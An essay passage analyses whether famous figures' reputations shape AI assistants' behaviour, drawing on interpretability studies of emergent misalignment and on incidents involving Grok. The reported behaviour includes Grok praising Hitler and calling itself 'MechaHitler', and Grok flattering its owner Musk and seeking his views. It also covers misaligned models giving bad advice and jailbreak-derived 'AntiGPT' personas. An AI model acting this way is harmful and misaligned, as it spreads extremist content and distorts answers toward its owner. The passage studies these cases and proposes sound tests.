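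Hardly anyone has heard of Budde or Bartels, so the model presumably has no stored reputation for either man and must infer what they are like from what they say and the surrounding text. The feature can therefore respond to a real person's bad character without a famous name. A few published examples can't show whether a famous name would activate it without any bad conduct.

Researchers could easily test this with the same autoencoder by running "Stalin was born in Gori" and "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" through the model and comparing the feature's activity. If Stalin's name alone activated the feature, his reputation could affect the assistant's behaviour through it. They could then measure the feature while the assistant answered the question about the flatmate. This might detect an effect too small to show in the advice, because in the training experiments the feature's activity rose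 when only 5% of the examples were bad, before any misbehaviour appeared.

So far, the evidence points more towards stock villains than historical ones. In four smaller open models, Vetter and colleagues found that the documents most relevant to such features were mainly blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters. The strongest feature in Qwen is labelled "Machiavellian Strategist", which probably refers to manipulation in general rather than to the author of *The Prince*. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini learned to give bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", characters that come more from users' attempts to get round ChatGPT's rules than from any dictator.

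Training that causes misalignment also weakens features linked to the assistant character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activation fell rather than rose. The feature that fell most is normally strongest on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misbehaviour below 1% in every misaligned model. But reducing it mainly made answers creative and whimsical, and reducing many of the features that protected against misbehaviour did little to cause it.

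That result resembles the theatrical prose at the far end of the Assistant Axis. A model that is less like the assistant becomes stranger, but that alone apparently doesn't make it malicious. Stalin's reputation would have to do more than move the model away from its usual role to make the assistant's advice harsher.

These experiments also don't test for leakage, in which a dictator's reputation would change the assistant's character, because they changed the character through bad training. The experiments on atrocity claims showed that such training can also change how a model represents praise for dictators, but that effect is the reverse of leakage.

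### Grok and Hitler

The best-known apparent case involves Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to posts on Elon Musk's social network X. In July 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robotic Hitler in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

xAI had changed Grok's instructions over the preceding weekend. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new version told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". It was also to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

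xAI itself blamed a later change. In the statement that appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company explained that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and others told it to match the tone of users' posts, eWeek reports.

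Changed instructions are therefore a strong candidate, and there is separate evidence that they can change Grok's answers. The Decoder describes tests in which *The New York Times* asked different versions of Grok the same questions. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. Comparing answers before and after a change gives much better evidence than a collection of shocking posts.

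The instructions that eWeek quotes don't mention Hitler, so they don't fully explain why Grok chose him. Perhaps a request to be offensive led the model to adopt an offensive character, and Hitler's reputation made him the obvious choice. This would be close to leakage, since xAI wanted political incorrectness, not a Hitler persona. But "MechaHitler" was also an existing internet joke, and a model could repeat it through word association, without any judgment of Hitler.

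Grok may also have been matching the tone of the posts it was replying to. If so, it would have given extremist answers in extremist threads, whatever it had learned about Hitler. Some users were also trying to provoke it. The Daily Dot traces the episode to an account that was probably fake, and reports that Grok's replies got worse when people asked it to elaborate. Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been too compliant with users.

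A few days later, Musk blamed the training. He wrote that he had spent hours on the instructions but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. His explanation and xAI's statement could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The old instructions might have triggered the offensive posts, and the pretraining text might have determined their content.

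The incident can't show how much each cause contributed, because the causes were all present at once. The posts that spread were also the most shocking ones, and nobody outside xAI knows how many ordinary replies Grok wrote under the same instructions. A proper test would need xAI's records to replay the original threads on the same version of Grok, with and without the old instructions, and with the provocative posts reworded.

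The name also reappeared after its original cause was gone. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the new Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts and answered "MechaHitler". Someone who saw only that answer might have wrongly concluded that the model identified with Hitler.

### Grok and Musk

In November 2025, Grok excessively praised a living person, Elon Musk. When a journalist asked it to name the greatest person in history, it chose Musk (MobileSyrup, 2025). It also rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. xAI appeared to be deleting such posts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

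Adversarial prompting, which means wording a request to trick a model into a bad answer, can explain some of the later examples, because users who noticed the pattern began inventing absurd contests. But The Daily Beast points out that many of the prompts were open-ended, and the journalist's question didn't mention Musk.

Some answers look like a halo effect. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* reports that Grok first hedged about LeBron James, then gave Musk the advantage in "holistic fitness" because he works 80 to 100 hours a week.

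Even so, Grok's admiration for Musk probably came from something particular to Grok, such as its instructions, admiring posts on X or its connection with him, rather than from his general reputation. Musk divides opinion sharply, so a model that reflected the public's view would be unlikely to put him above everyone else in history.

Some earlier evidence supports the connection. In July, Grok 4 searched for Musk's views before answering contested questions, although its official instructions didn't tell it to. It didn't do this when asked about the best type of mango. The Decoder reports Willison's explanation that Grok can identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the instructions, so the searches may have stopped by November, but a tendency to side with Musk could have remained.

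To help separate these causes, xAI could tell the same model that another company had made it, then ask again who the greatest person in history is. If the model named that company's owner, its answer would reflect a bias toward whoever it was told owned it. If it still named Musk, the training text or the remaining instructions would be more likely explanations. Other companies' chatbots would be a useful comparison, but they differ from Grok in too many ways to isolate the cause.

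### The remorseful Nazis

A chatbot can also make a notorious person seem too good. In 2023, an app called Historical Figures, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, let people chat with simulations of famous dead people. Its simulations of Nazi leaders, including Heinrich Himmler, who oversaw the Holocaust, expressed remorse. Users had asked for this role-play, so it isn't evidence about the default assistant, but it shows how misleading a persona's tone can be.

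Himmler's record doesn't support the remorse. In a speech to SS officers at Posen in October 1943, he spoke of the extermination of the Jews as something to be proud of. His reputation doesn't seem to support the remorse either, since people remember him as a murderer and not as someone who repented.

One obvious explanation is that safety training softened the character, which would fit the weak portrayals of villains in controlled tests. The app's developers might also have instructed the model to make characters polite or educational. Some users may have asked the simulated Himmler whether he was sorry, which invites an apology. Screenshots don't usually show the instructions or the earlier conversation, so they can't rule out any of these explanations.

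The persona's remorse may still have come from Himmler's reputation. The model was trained on many condemnations of Himmler and very little of his own writing, so when asked for his view of the Holocaust, it may have restated those condemnations in the first person. If so, the persona would sound kinder the more negative the model's representation of Himmler was, and a test that scored only harmful answers would mistake a stronger effect of reputation for a weaker one.

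Researchers could also use the legend that Salieri poisoned Mozart. They could ask a Salieri persona, without mentioning poison, whether he has any regrets about Mozart. Safety training might make the persona gentle, but it would not explain a confession to murder. If he confessed, the model would be basing his answer on his reputation.
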